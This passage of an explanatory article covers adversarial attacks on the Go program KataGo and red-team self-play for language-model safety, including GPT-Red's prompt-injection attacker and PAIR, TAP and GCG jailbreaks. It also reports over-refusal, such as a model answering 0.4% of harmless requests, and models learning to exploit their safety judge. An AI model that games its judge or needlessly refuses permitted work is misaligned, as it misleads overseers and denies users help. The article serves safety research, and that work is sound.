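| June 2022 (before the repair) | Original cyclic | 10 million | 72% | 10% |
| May 2023 | Fine-tuned cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
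| December 2023 | Fine-tuned cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Fine-tuned cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| May 2024 | Fine-tuned cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024 | Fine-tuned cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

The researchers trained a different adversary for each of the defended networks, starting from an earlier one.

In the *gift attack*, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, which a human would not do. KataGo could normally capture one stone back, but the adversary arranges the position so that this would repeat an earlier state of the board, which the rules forbid. One of the adversary's dead groups then comes back to life.

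Tseng and colleagues found this attack by starting from an early version of the original adversary, one that had not yet learned to exploit rings. Wu later found that older KataGo networks also misjudged the gift positions, so the weakness probably existed before the repair.

In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from the gift attack and the latest cyclic attack to the stored set. By May, the cyclic adversary's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits, and the gift adversary's from 91% to 0% at 512 visits. The cyclic adversary's win rate fell faster than the original adversary's had after the first repair, which took several hundred million training steps.

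Tseng and colleagues then trained the adversary that beat the May 2024 network. This adversary builds a larger, more elongated ring. The 9% in the table includes the computation used to train the earlier adversaries it developed from. The new training alone took 293 GPU-days (days of work for one graphics processor), compared with about 41,500 for KataGo. An attacker who already had the earlier adversaries would therefore need only 0.7% of the computation used to train KataGo.

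### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's stored positions covered a few attacks and made up a tiny part of its training. Tseng and colleagues also tested a more intensive defence, starting from the June 2022 network. In each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. Researchers have since set up similar contests between attackers and defenders for language models.

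This defence stored the opponent instead of positions. KataGo played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself. Playing whole games is less efficient than starting from chosen positions, but it doesn't require knowing what the attack looks like.

Ordinary games were there to preserve KataGo's general strength. A game of self-play produces twice as much data for learning moves, because KataGo learns from both sides, so 82% of games provided about 90% of that data:

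(2 × 82) / (2 × 82 + 18) ≈ 0.90

In preliminary experiments, cutting the self-play share of the data to 80% or less often made KataGo much weaker, while raising it to 95% or more slowed learning against the adversary. KataGo's *Extra Networks* describes a network trained without such a mixture. For a few months in 2023, it trained only on 9 × 9 boards, including many positions that the main networks had misjudged. It became one of the strongest networks at that size, but according to its description, it "will have forgotten" how to judge other sizes accurately.

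Even with the mixture, the final network lost 66% of its games against the original KataGo when both used 4,096 visits. It was still far stronger than any human.

### Old attacks stayed beaten

Across the nine rounds, each new version of KataGo soon won over 95% of games at 256 visits against the adversary it trained with, and it kept beating the adversaries from earlier rounds. In the discussion where Wu explained the miscounting, another participant had instead predicted that if KataGo learned to avoid rings in one corner, the adversary would move to another, and KataGo would forget the first corner while learning about the second.

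The new versions of KataGo still lost a significant share of games when search was limited to 16 visits. Their defense against the attack therefore depended partly on search correcting the network's mistakes.

Tseng and colleagues suggest that the old defences lasted because KataGo's training window still held data from every round. KataGo trains on a sliding window of recent positions, and the window grows as training produces more data:

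m = m₀ + (0.4 · m₀^0.35 / 0.65) · (N^0.65 − m₀^0.65)

where N is the number of positions produced so far and m₀ is 250,000. At the start of the first round N was about 2.9 billion, which gives a window of about 68 million positions. The nine rounds of defence took 256 million training steps. At KataGo's usual rate of about 250,000 new positions per million steps, that is about 64 million positions, so all nine rounds just fitted into the window.

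The researchers had not planned this, and in a much longer contest the earliest games would eventually leave the window, as old transitions leave an ordinary replay buffer. The explanation is plausible, but nobody tested it by repeating the experiment with a smaller window. The adversaries could still beat older versions of KataGo, even though their data from each round left their training window during the next. Keeping an old skill therefore doesn't always require old data, at least when the new skill also works against old opponents.

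### New attacks still worked

The final network had never trained against the ninth adversary. Tseng and colleagues also attacked the network with two new adversaries from outside the nine rounds. One started from the early version of the original adversary, before it had learned the cyclic attack, and the other started from the finished version.

| Attack on the final network | Win rate at 512 visits | Win rate at 4,096 visits | Win rate at 65,536 visits | Training compute, as a share of the defender's |
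|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth-round adversary | Not listed | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| Fresh adversary, early start | 81% | 4% | Not listed | Under 5% |
| Fresh adversary, later start | 91% | 5% | Not listed | 9% |

The defender's compute includes the compute used to train all the adversaries it faced. If we exclude that training, the shares rise to about 33%, 6% and 11%.

All three attacks were cyclic. They differed in details such as the shape of the group inside the ring, but a human can use the same defence against all of them. KataGo did not learn this general defence from its examples, so it could still lose to a new adversary after beating every past one, just as the humanoid could still fall after passing its stored tests.

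The fresh attacks were much weaker when KataGo searched more, but the ninth adversary was not, even though its training never used more than 512 visits. The fresh adversaries' lower win rates therefore show only that these two training runs did not produce an attack that works at high search, not that the final network is safe there.

### A network that sees the whole board

If networks miscount round the ring because they pass information between neighbours, a different kind of network might avoid the error. Tseng and colleagues tested this with a *vision transformer*, which can combine information from distant parts of the board within one layer. They trained it from scratch by self-play for 563 GPU-days. With 32,768 visits, it played at roughly the level of the best human players, and with 65,536 it won two of three games against professionals.

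The original adversary, which had trained only against convolutional networks, won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits. This is a small share, but amateurs can beat this adversary. After fine-tuning, it won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. The adversary's total training took 4.7 times as much compute as the transformer's, mostly because the transformer had trained so briefly. The fine-tuning took 409 GPU-days, about 73% of the compute used to train the transformer.

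The transformer's vulnerability appeared early in training and did not decrease as the model grew stronger. The model also misjudged a ring on an 11 × 11 board, where even a large ring is fairly small. Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks are not the cause of the weakness, although a much deeper transformer might behave differently. They think self-play is a more likely cause, because a player that meets only copies of itself has little chance to discover certain strategies.

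This result counts against the part of Wu's explanation that concerns convolutional networks. The other part, that rings are too rare in ordinary games for the network to learn them well, could apply to a transformer too. The experiment does not show whether a transformer would learn a more general defence from stored positions, because the one tested never trained on any.

### The case for optimism

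Defending against a known attack takes much less compute than finding one. Over the nine rounds, KataGo's side of the training took 282 GPU-days and the adversaries' took 5,114, about 18 times as much. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program fully, but they see the compute needed to find those attacks as the main obstacle. In rounds 5 to 8, the adversaries never progressed beyond opponents with 64 visits, and the researchers doubt how much KataGo could learn from such weak attacks.

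There is some evidence that the defences made attacks harder. The two new adversaries won only 4% and 5% of games at 4,096 visits, while the original adversary had won 97% against the undefended network. For the first, the step from 256 to 1,024 visits took slightly more than four times the training compute. The attacks also seem to have become less varied. The adversary that beat the December 2023 network built almost the same shape inside its ring every time, perhaps because training had closed off other options.

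At low search, however, the final network was no harder to attack than the original. The first fresh adversary was winning over 60% of games at 256 visits after 500 GPU-days, sooner than the original adversary learned to beat the undefended KataGo. A lack of progress at high search is only weak evidence of safety, because the original adversary improved little for several hundred GPU-days before suddenly finding a strategy that worked there.

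Wu is less hopeful about collecting enough examples. In an undated Go Magic interview, *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, he says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it once got wrong, but that the underlying problem is "still unsolved". The difficulty is the number of possible combinations. A fight around a ring can vary in the number of liberties on each side, whether they are shared, the size of the enclosed spaces, and how other groups interact with it. Just ten such features with two versions each would give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 kinds of fight. A human can often grasp the idea from a few examples, but a network seems to need examples of most combinations.

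Whether Tseng and colleagues' hope or Wu's doubt is right therefore depends on how far each new example generalises. If training on one kind of ring also fixes a hundred others, a moderate collection could be enough. The nine rounds suggest that it fixes far fewer, although the adversaries changed only gradually between rounds and covered a small part of the possible variety.

### Archiving many kinds of failure

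Once an adversary has found one winning strategy, its training gives it little incentive to look for another. MADRID, a method described in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (a 2024 doctoral thesis), searches for many different failures at once without training an opponent. Its target was TiZero, a trained policy that controls a team in a simulated football game.

MADRID divides the pitch into 160 areas according to where the ball is. For each area, it keeps a separate entry for each of several *reference policies*, which are existing policies that it uses for comparison. It then repeats these steps:

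1. Take a position from the archive and change it slightly.
2. Run the game from the new position to estimate TiZero's regret, using the matching reference policy.
3. Store the new position if its regret is higher than that of the position already in the same entry.

If the archive holds a position near the left corner with a regret of 0.4, a new position in the same area with a regret of 0.6 would replace it. A position near the halfway line with a regret of 0.3 could still enter the archive if no stored position in its own area had a higher regret. Positions are therefore compared only with others in the same area, so a single serious weakness can't fill the archive. One weakness MADRID found concerns the offside rule.

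This avoids the most compute-intensive part of the KataGo contest, but MADRID depends on good reference policies, just as PAIRED depends on its second agent. It can also miss differences between positions that its archive doesn't track. For example, an archive that sorted Go positions only by the location of the ring could fill up with one kind of fight in every part of the board. MADRID is a way to diagnose a policy, and the thesis does not test whether training on the archived football positions would make TiZero more robust.

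### KataGo's networks since 2024

KataGo has changed a great deal since the latest of these attacks. Its main training run adopted a larger convolutional network in April 2026 and its first transformers on 25 August, according to KataGo's training log. By mid-September, training with the transformers was going well, and one has since become the strongest network in the run.

The playing strengths in the log come from games between KataGo networks, which would not reveal a weakness that the networks share. No one appears to have published an attempt to train an adversary against any KataGo network released after May 2024, so the success rate of cyclic attacks on the 2025 and 2026 networks is unknown. If the training run still uses the stored positions, attacking one of its transformers would show whether that kind of network can learn a more general defence from those positions.

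## Language-model safety training that revisits failed defences

Safety training for language models relies on a second model to judge whether an answer is safe, because no rule decides this the way the rules of Go decide who has won. This judge serves as the oracle, but it can be wrong. The rest of the approach carries over. The start state is a prompt, and the adversary is usually a language model that rewrites a harmful request until the model under training, the *defender*, answers it. A failure is either an unsafe answer or a needless refusal of a harmless request.

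Regret is easier to calculate here than in driving. A car may start in a state where every action ends in a crash, but a model can always refuse a harmful request. If the judge gives refusals the top score, regret is that score minus the reward the model earned. So if the judge scored the response correctly, a low reward on a harmful prompt marks a true failure state.

### A pool of attacks that worked

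Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, trained a single language model to play both attacker and defender, a method they call Safety Self-Play. The model receives one of 5,000 harmful goals, writes an attack prompt for it, and then answers its own prompt. A separate judge model scores the answer from 1 (a refusal or safe redirection) to 5 (full compliance). The two rewards are

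r_def = (5 − score) / 4 and r_att = (score − 1) / 4

They always add up to 1, so one role gains exactly what the other loses.

Cases with low rewards go into an *experience pool* with two parts. If the defence reward is below 0.5, the pool stores the attack prompt so that the defender can face it again. If the attack reward is below 0.5, the pool stores the goal so that the attacker can retry it. A score of 4 or 5 therefore counts as a failed defence, a score of 1 or 2 as a failed attack, and a score of 3 as neither.

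Later batches mix new exchanges with stored ones. To choose the stored ones, the method uses *upper-confidence-bound* (UCB) sampling, a rule from the problem of choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. It gives a bonus to options with few trials, because their value is the least certain:

priority = (1 − r̄) + c · √(ln N / (n + 1))

Here r̄ is the item's latest reward, n is the number of times training has replayed it, and c is √2. The paper defines N as the size of that part of the pool in its text, but as the total number of replays in its algorithm. Each part of the pool settled at about 80 items, so with N = 80 the rule works out as follows:

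| Stored attack | Latest score | Reward | Replays so far | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | 7 | 1 + 1.05 = 2.05 |
| B | 4 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 + 2.96 = 3.71 |
| C | 4 | 0.25 | 7 | 0.75 + 1.05 = 1.80 |

Attack B comes first, although attack A did more damage. Stored attacks can only have a reward of 0 or 0.25, because attacks with a reward of 0.5 or more leave the pool. Severity can therefore change the priority by at most 0.25, whereas a first replay lowers it by 0.87. In practice, the rule mostly cycles through the stored attacks and uses severity to break near-ties.

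An item is dropped from replay once its reward reaches 0.5. A score of 3 is enough, even though the paper's tests count a score of 3 or more as a successful attack. Because each replay overwrites the old reward, a single good answer is also enough. An attack that still scores 4 or 5 in 60% of attempts has a 78% chance of being dropped within three replays.

### Results with and without the pool

Wang and colleagues tested four models against six published attack methods, using harmful goals that were not in the training set. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded, averaged over the six methods.

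| Model | Original | Separate attacker and defender | No pool | Pool, uniform sampling | Pool, UCB sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.7% | 6.2% | 5.1% | 4.2% | 2.0% |
| Vicuna-7B | 81.3% | 11.3% | 9.4% | 8.4% | 6.5% |
| Llama3-8B | 68.4% | 5.9% | 4.6% | 4.0% | 2.1% |
| Mistral3-8B | 74.9% | 8.0% | 6.5% | 5.6% | 5.3% |

(For one Vicuna test the paper gives both 5.1% and 10.1%. The last column uses the higher figure, which comes from the same comparison as the other versions.)

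Self-play without a pool already stops most attacks. Adding the full pool removes more than half of the remaining successful attacks for Qwen and Llama, 31% for Vicuna and 20% for Mistral. Some of that gain may come from extra training, since replay adds examples to each batch, but uniform replay also adds them and lowered average attack success rates by only 0.6 to 1 points. UCB sampling lowered them by a further 0.3 to 2.2 points, which is surprisingly large for a rule that mostly rotates through the pool. Uniform sampling did slightly better than UCB in 4 of the 24 combinations of model and attack.

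Wang and colleagues also cite their training curves as evidence of a cycle of catastrophic forgetting. Without the pool, the attack and defence rewards mirror each other around 0.5 with no upward trend. But the two rewards add up to 1 in every exchange, so the curves would mirror each other whether or not the model forgot anything. With the pool, both curves can rise together, probably because the replayed goals and replayed attacks come from different exchanges.

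The paper shows that most early attacks had left the pool by the end of training. This is weak evidence that the finished model still resists them, because the method removes an attack after one acceptable answer and never rechecks it. Running the early successful attacks again on the finished model would be a better test.

### Checking old attacks more than once

Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *DACE*, criticise Safety Self-Play for letting one lucky refusal lower the priority of a dangerous attack. Their archive keeps two counts for each attack. The count s rises when at least one of four sampled answers is unsafe, and f rises when all four are safe. The estimated danger is

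p̂ = (1 + s) / (2 + s + f)

A new attack starts with s = 1 and f = 0, so its estimate is 2/3. One safe replay lowers the estimate to 1/2, and a second lowers it to 2/5. The archive then removes the attack, because its estimate is below 0.45 and s + f exceeds 2. According to the paper's appendix, removal takes more replays than this, but that contradicts its formula. Both counts also shrink by 10% each round, so older evidence counts for less.

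For each attack, the method draws a random danger level from the range that the counts make plausible. It then replays the 32 attacks with the highest draws, along with 64 new ones. This favours attacks known to be dangerous but sometimes picks ones whose danger is uncertain.

When Yu and colleagues switched off replay, early attacks from the archive succeeded 3.4 times as often. This is more direct evidence that replay protects old defences than the Safety Self-Play curves are. In a separate test, they ran saved attackers against defenders from later rounds, and no more than 1.88% of the attacks succeeded.

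Their formal measure of forgetting is less useful. For attacks that worked earlier, it calculates how much the success rate has risen since. If an attack's success rate falls from 80% to 5% and then climbs back to 80%, the measured forgetting is zero. Comparing the current rate with the lowest past rate would detect the relapse, much as RARE compares a policy with its best past score.

### Self-play without stored attacks

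In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) also use one model for both roles, but their system, first released in 2025 as Self-RedTeam, keeps no archive. They prove that the defender answers every possible prompt safely at the game's *Nash equilibrium*, the point where neither side can gain by changing alone. This holds if the judge gives −1 to every unsafe answer and at least 0 to every safe one, including a plain refusal.

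The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that, at equilibrium, the defender gives an unsafe answer to some prompt. An attacker that always sent this prompt would hold the defender's reward to −1, and the equilibrium attacker must do at least as well. But the defender could earn at least 0 by refusing everything, so this is not an equilibrium.

A defender at equilibrium would not need an archive, because it would already handle every old attack. As Liu and colleagues acknowledge, however, the theorem doesn't show that training reaches equilibrium. Until it does, an old defence isn't guaranteed to last. A response also counts as safe whenever the judge scores it as safe, even if the judge is wrong.

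Experiments show why the attacker and defender need to train against each other. When the attacker trained against a fixed defender, its prompts covered only a few themes, and 86.3% of them used the same tactic, out of 35 known tactics. In self-play, where both train, no tactic appeared in more than 30% of prompts. For a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, training the defender on a fixed set of attacks lowered the attack success rate on a separate set of adversarial prompts from 74.2% to 51.4%, while self-play lowered it to 27.2%.

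Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) train the attacker and defender as separate models in AdvGame, which they first presented in December 2025 in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*. They argue that a model able to write harmful attacks will itself be unsafe if someone prompts it to write them. Safety Self-Play did worse with separate models, but the two systems differ too much for that result to settle whether the attacker and defender should be separate.

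AdvGame also drops zero-sum rewards, under which an attacker could win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal. Instead, it rewards the attacker for getting the defender to comply with a harmful request or refuse a harmless one.

AdvGame keeps no attacks either, but it keeps a running average of each model's weights and uses the averaged models to generate its training data. Without the averaging, the attack success rate on one set of adversarial prompts rose from 8.5% to 49.5%. Paulus and colleagues suggest that averaging stops the models from overfitting to their latest changes. However, the average mostly reflects recent policies and can't bring back a particular attack.

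### Keeping opponents instead of attacks

OpenAI keeps a varied set of defenders for its attacker, GPT-Red. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (*GPT-Red*, 2026) trained the attacker mainly on *prompt injection*, which means planting malicious instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page or an email. The training used roughly as much computation as the reinforcement learning behind OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models.

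In preliminary runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. GPT-Red therefore trained against many defenders at once, including earlier models up to GPT-5.5. In a test with nine frozen defenders, attacks found for one did not always work on the other eight, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each model's particular weaknesses.

Wallace and colleagues also ran saved versions of an attacker against earlier and later versions of a defender. Later attackers were almost always better against every version, so they had not forgotten how to beat old defenders. The test is less informative about whether the defender kept its old defences, because an early attacker could fail against a late defender either because those defences lasted or because the attacker was weak. Replaying individual attacks that had once worked would distinguish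 these explanations.

### New attacks

Old attacks are an easier test than the new ones a defender must face when people are still looking for weaknesses. Paulus and colleagues ran attack methods that adapt to the model under test. PAIR and TAP produce readable prompts, and GCG produces strings that make little sense to a reader. Each figure is the share of harmful requests for which the attack succeeded. AdvGame's own attacker had ten attempts at each request.

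| Defender | PAIR | TAP | GCG | AdvGame's attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 45.0% | 48.8% | 61.6% | 55.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Self-RedTeam | 37.2% | 40.3% | 23.4% | 40.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AdvGame | 7.2% | 10.0% | 25.3% | 11.3% |
| Llama3.1-8B, original | 42.5% | 49.0% | 42.8% | 34.4% |
| Llama3.1-8B, Self-RedTeam | 23.7% | 34.5% | 25.3% | 15.9% |
| Llama3.1-8B, AdvGame | 9.1% | 12.8% | 24.4% | 9.7% |

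AdvGame is far more robust than Self-RedTeam against readable attacks, the kind it trains on. The two are about equal against GCG. AdvGame's protection seems to extend to new attacks of a similar kind, but less so to different ones. DACE, which trains on single prompts, has the same limitation. Multi-turn attacks still succeeded against its Qwen model for 79.1% of harmful goals, down from 94.9% for the original model.

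OpenAI used attacks from GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of one set of attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also kept several datasets and all agentic coding tasks out of training to use as tests. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks in these tests. When GPT-Red searched for new attacks in another unfamiliar set of scenarios, fewer than 4% of its attempts succeeded.

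On one especially hard class of attacks, resistance rose from 5.2% in GPT-5.1 to 95.9% in GPT-5.6. These models differ in much more than their exposure to GPT-Red, so the gain can't all be attributed to its attacks. A controlled experiment with a smaller model provides better evidence for the method. In that experiment, training against a learning attacker improved robustness faster and further than training against a fixed one.

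The 4% figure also comes from an attacker trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. In Go, the defended network looked secure until researchers trained a new adversary against it.

### Harmless requests

A model that refuses everything would pass all of these safety tests. Liu and colleagues found a method that nearly eliminated harmful answers from a Llama model but cut the share of harmless requests the model answered from 92.4% to 0.4%.

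Safety Self-Play has no direct protection against needless refusals. All of its training goals are harmful, a refusal always earns the full defence reward, and the pool never stores a needless refusal. In a test of over-caution, the trained models refused 24% to 25% of the safe prompts, fewer than the four other defences in the comparison. The paper gives no figure for the original models, so it is unclear how much of this caution came from the training. Qwen's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 79.5 to 72.6 after training.

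Self-RedTeam and AdvGame include harmless requests in training and reward the attacker for provoking a refusal. Self-RedTeam lowered a Llama model's compliance with harmless prompts that look harmful from 98.4% to 93.6%. AdvGame lowered compliance from 100% to 94.4% in a Qwen model and from 98.8% to 69.9% in a Llama model.

Paulus and colleagues also trained their own copy of Self-RedTeam on Llama and, using a different judge, measured its compliance at only 72.8%. A method's measured effect on compliance can therefore depend heavily on who trains the model and how they score it. GPT-Red's defenders earn their reward only if they resist the injection and finish the original task, which discourages them from giving up on the task. Wallace and colleagues write that they measured over-refusal, but the main text reports no results.

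### When the judge is wrong

A pool that collects low rewards also collects the judge's mistakes, which make up a larger share of new entries as the defender improves. Suppose the judge catches every unsafe answer but wrongly flags 2% of safe ones. If 30% of answers are unsafe, 1,000 answers produce 300 real failures and 14 false ones. If only 1% are unsafe, they produce 10 real failures and about 20 false ones, so two-thirds of the new entries are mistakes.

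The judge's random mistakes do little lasting harm, because a falsely flagged prompt will probably pass at its next replay. But if the judge always flags a safe and helpful answer to a certain prompt, the prompt stays in the pool until the model gives some other answer, most likely a refusal. Replay then trains the model to be needlessly cautious.

The judge can also remove real failures by randomly marking unsafe answers as safe. If it misses 10% of unsafe answers, an attack that always works has only a 35% chance of surviving ten replays in Safety Self-Play. Over time, the pool loses real failures while keeping the judge's consistent errors.

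Such errors do occur. Yu and colleagues left sexual content out of DACE's categories because the judge misclassified harmless prompts on that subject far more often than harmless prompts on other subjects. GPT-Red's attackers learned to exploit edge cases in which a reasonable answer technically violates an automatic check. Wallace and colleagues use further checks to reject invalid attacks, but acknowledge that some noise remains. When they ran a set of human-written attacks on GPT-5.6, inspection showed that the only recorded success was a grading error.

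Counting every success equally can also mislead. In *CHASE* (2026), the attacker's success rate rose from 51% to 76% over three rounds of attack and defence, but its successes became much less convincing. Average harm scores on separate attacks fell from 0.272 to 0.115. A pool that recorded only success or failure would have filled with these weaker successes.

AdvGame reduces judge error by having the judge compare two answers instead of scoring each one. When Paulus and colleagues switched to separate scores, the rewards during training looked better, but the attack success rate on a set of adversarial prompts rose from 8.5% to 30.8%. The models had apparently learned to exploit the judge. But a comparison doesn't provide the absolute score that a pool like Safety Self-Play's needs, because the better of two answers may still be unsafe.

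Another safeguard is a second judge. Liu and colleagues trained a model with one judge and tested it with another, and the safety gains remained. Yu and colleagues rescored their results with two other judges, and DACE still outperformed the earlier method they compared it with. Both checks came after training, but a second judge could also review failures before they enter the pool, which would remove errors that the two judges don't share.

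## Solved problems that language models lose again during training

The pools of failed defences in safety training hold only prompts a model has got wrong. But models can also start failing problems they used to solve every time. ReMind, a method from June 2026, therefore stores solved problems and retests the model on them. Two years earlier, experiments with robots and games had shown how models lose these abilities.

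### Skills that fade before the agent needs them

Wołczyk and colleagues studied agents that start a new task with some of the skills it requires. They divide the task's states into *close* ones, which the agent reaches straight away, and *far* ones, which it reaches only after learning to handle the close ones. In a *state coverage gap*, the agent begins with a good policy for the far states and a poor one for the close states. While it practises in the close states, it may forget how to act in the far ones before it reaches them.

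In one test, a simulated robot arm had to hammer in a nail, push an object, pull a peg out of a wall and push an object around a wall in a single episode. The arm could already do the last two tasks. With ordinary fine-tuning, it lost this ability while learning the first two, and overall it did no better than an arm trained from scratch. After 100,000 steps, its success rate on the last task was zero, although the policy still gave a high probability to some of the right actions.

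The best remedy was *behavioural cloning*. Before fine-tuning, the researchers saved a set of far states and the original policy's action probabilities in each. During fine-tuning, they penalised the new policy for departing from those probabilities. The arm then completed all four jobs in 80% of episodes.

They also tested an agent on *NetHack*, a game set in a large dungeon. The agent had learned by imitating a rule-based program, scored about 5,000 points and rarely left the first level. Fine-tuning alone made it worse. The score rose to over 10,000 with *kickstarting*, which also penalises departures from the original policy, but in the states the agent is currently visiting. Wołczyk and colleagues attribute the losses to a related problem, the *imperfect cloning gap*. The original policy was decent throughout the dungeon, but small copying errors kept the agent from reaching the deeper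 levels, so it lost its skills there during fine-tuning.

Kickstarting failed completely on the robot arm, because it also held the arm to its original behaviour in the close states, where that behaviour was useless. In *NetHack*, kickstarting did not preserve the agent's skill well at a puzzle level deeper in the dungeon, which the agent didn't visit early in fine-tuning. Behavioural cloning kept training the agent on stored data from that level. Stored states therefore matter most for skills that the current policy doesn't get to use.

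Both remedies copy a policy that was good before training began. A language model may learn to solve a problem only partway through training, so copying its original policy would not preserve the solution.

### Why a solved problem stops teaching the model

*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* trains a language model on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes a group of answers to each problem and earns 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one. GRPO, a widely used algorithm for this kind of training, compares each answer with the rest of its group. Ren, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Failures*, write this *group-relative advantage* as

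Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

where rᵢ is the reward for answer i, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

If 12 of 16 answers are correct, μ is 0.75 and σ is √(0.75 × 0.25) ≈ 0.433. Each correct answer gets 0.25 / 0.433 ≈ +0.58, and each wrong one gets −0.75 / 0.433 ≈ −1.73. If all 16 are correct, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. (σ is then zero too, so implementations add a small constant to it to avoid dividing by zero.)

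| Correct answers out of 16 | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0 | None wrong |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 12 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 0 | None correct | 0 |

A problem that the model always solves contributes nothing to the reward part of the update. That part comes entirely from problems with mixed results, and it can make the model worse at the solved problem because the model uses the same weights for all of them.

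The training signal returns as soon as the model makes a mistake. When 15 of 16 answers are correct, the wrong one has an advantage of −3.87, so training pushes strongly against it. But this happens only if the model attempts the problem again. Training usually goes through the whole set of problems before repeating any, so in a run with a single pass, the model never sees a problem again.

### Gains that hide losses

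Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, call a prompt *mastered* when every answer in its group is correct. If Mₜ is the set of mastered prompts at step t, then

Retention = |Mₜ ∩ Mₜ₊Δ| / |Mₜ|

is the share of them that the model still masters Δ steps later. Suppose that a model has mastered 1,000 prompts, and later 1,100, of which 800 were in the first set. The total has risen by 100, but the model has gained 300 prompts and lost 200, so its retention is 80%. Qin and colleagues call this combination of gains and losses *correct-set turnover*.

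Researchers used GRPO to train Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads images and text, on 123,000 difficult problems. Its accuracy on separate validation problems levelled off after about 100 steps. Over the same period, the number of validation problems it had once solved but now got wrong rose steadily.

In one run with ReMind, the model retried prompts it had already mastered. It gave both correct and wrong answers in 269 of 1,275 such reviews (21%). Qin and colleagues call this partial regression, but some of it is probably chance. By default, the model answers a prompt eight times per review. If it solves a prompt 97% of the time, it has a 22% chance of getting at least one of the eight answers wrong, so prompts like this could produce a similar rate of mixed results without any forgetting.

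A controlled experiment gives better evidence. The researchers trained from the same saved version of the model, reviewing a set of mastered prompts either immediately or after a delay of 5, 10, 20 or 40 steps. They measured how many of these prompts the model still answered correctly in all 16 attempts. When the delayed review began, the model had retained fewer prompts than with immediate review, and the gap was larger for longer delays.

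Qin and colleagues conclude that review should come early, before losses build up. Until the delayed review begins, however, the comparison is between some practice and none. It shows that losses grow the longer a model goes without practice, but not that delaying review does lasting damage. With the 20-step delay, retention improved once the review took place.

### A queue of solved problems

ReMind adds a queue of mastered prompts to ordinary training:

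1. When the model answers a new prompt correctly eight times out of eight, the prompt joins the back of the queue with a probability of 25%.
2. At every fifth training step, up to 25 of the batch's 256 prompts come from the front of the queue. The model writes eight new answers to each, and the usual update learns from them.
3. If all eight answers are correct, the prompt leaves the queue.
4. If any answer is wrong, the prompt goes to the back of the queue for another review.

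Reviewed prompts replace new ones, so the model generates no more answers than before. Reviews make up about 2% of all training prompts. The queue stores only a reference to each prompt and no old answers.

The danger buffer in intrinsic fear never deletes a state, whereas ReMind drops a prompt after one successful review. The review is strict about reliability because all eight answers must be correct, so a prompt that the model solves 90% of the time has only a 43% chance of passing. But it doesn't test for later forgetting, because all eight answers come from the same version of the model.

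The queue's entry requirement also partly replaces an oracle. The model has already solved every queued prompt eight times, so a later failure can't mean that the problem is impossible. But if the program that checks the answers accepts wrong ones, the queue will fill with problems that the model never solved.

The reviews came later than they should have if the argument for early review is right. The prompts that passed had spent a median of 71 steps in the queue, much longer than the longest delay in the controlled experiment. The queue peaked at about 1,600 prompts. At an average of five reviews per step, the last of these would have waited about 320 steps of a roughly 480-step training run.

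Judging by the log, few failed prompts got a second review. There were 269 failures, but only 65 of the 1,006 prompts that left the queue had failed an earlier review. Most repairs, if there were any, must therefore have come from the update made during the failed review. Putting failed prompts at the front of the queue would retest them sooner, but Qin and colleagues did not try this.

### Higher scores from a small share of reviews

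The researchers added ReMind to three training algorithms and measured average accuracy on eight benchmarks of reasoning about images and text. DAPO filters out prompts whose answers are all correct or all wrong, and VCRL favours prompts with mixed results. Before training, the model scored 57.88%.

| Algorithm | Without ReMind | With ReMind |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 60.25% | 64.06% |
| DAPO | 61.02% | 64.46% |
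| VCRL | 63.42% | 64.96% |

The gains over GRPO varied widely between tests. Accuracy on WeMath, a test of visual mathematics, rose from 56.57% to 66.38%. On MMBench, a broader test, it rose by only 0.12 points. Three further runs of GRPO with ReMind averaged between 64.16% and 64.21%, so the score with reviews is repeatable. The size of the gain is less certain because the researchers report only one GRPO run without reviews.

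Raising the share of reviews above 2% of training prompts did not help. The average was 62.98% with reviews at about 1% of prompts, 64.06% at 2%, 63.19% at 4% and 62.83% at 10%. Qin and colleagues suggest that a larger share takes too much practice away from new problems. This is plausible, because about four in five reviews found no mistake and so gave the model nothing to learn from.

Training for longer didn't match ReMind either. After two passes through the data, GRPO solved 49.7% of the validation problems, compared with 53.9% after one pass with ReMind.

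### When to stop practising a problem

*ExGRPO* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2025) stores correct answers to problems that the model solves only some of the time. Once the model solves a problem in every attempt, ExGRPO moves it from the replay buffer to a *retired set*. This is almost the opposite of ReMind's rule, which makes a problem a candidate for the queue at the point where ExGRPO stops replaying it.

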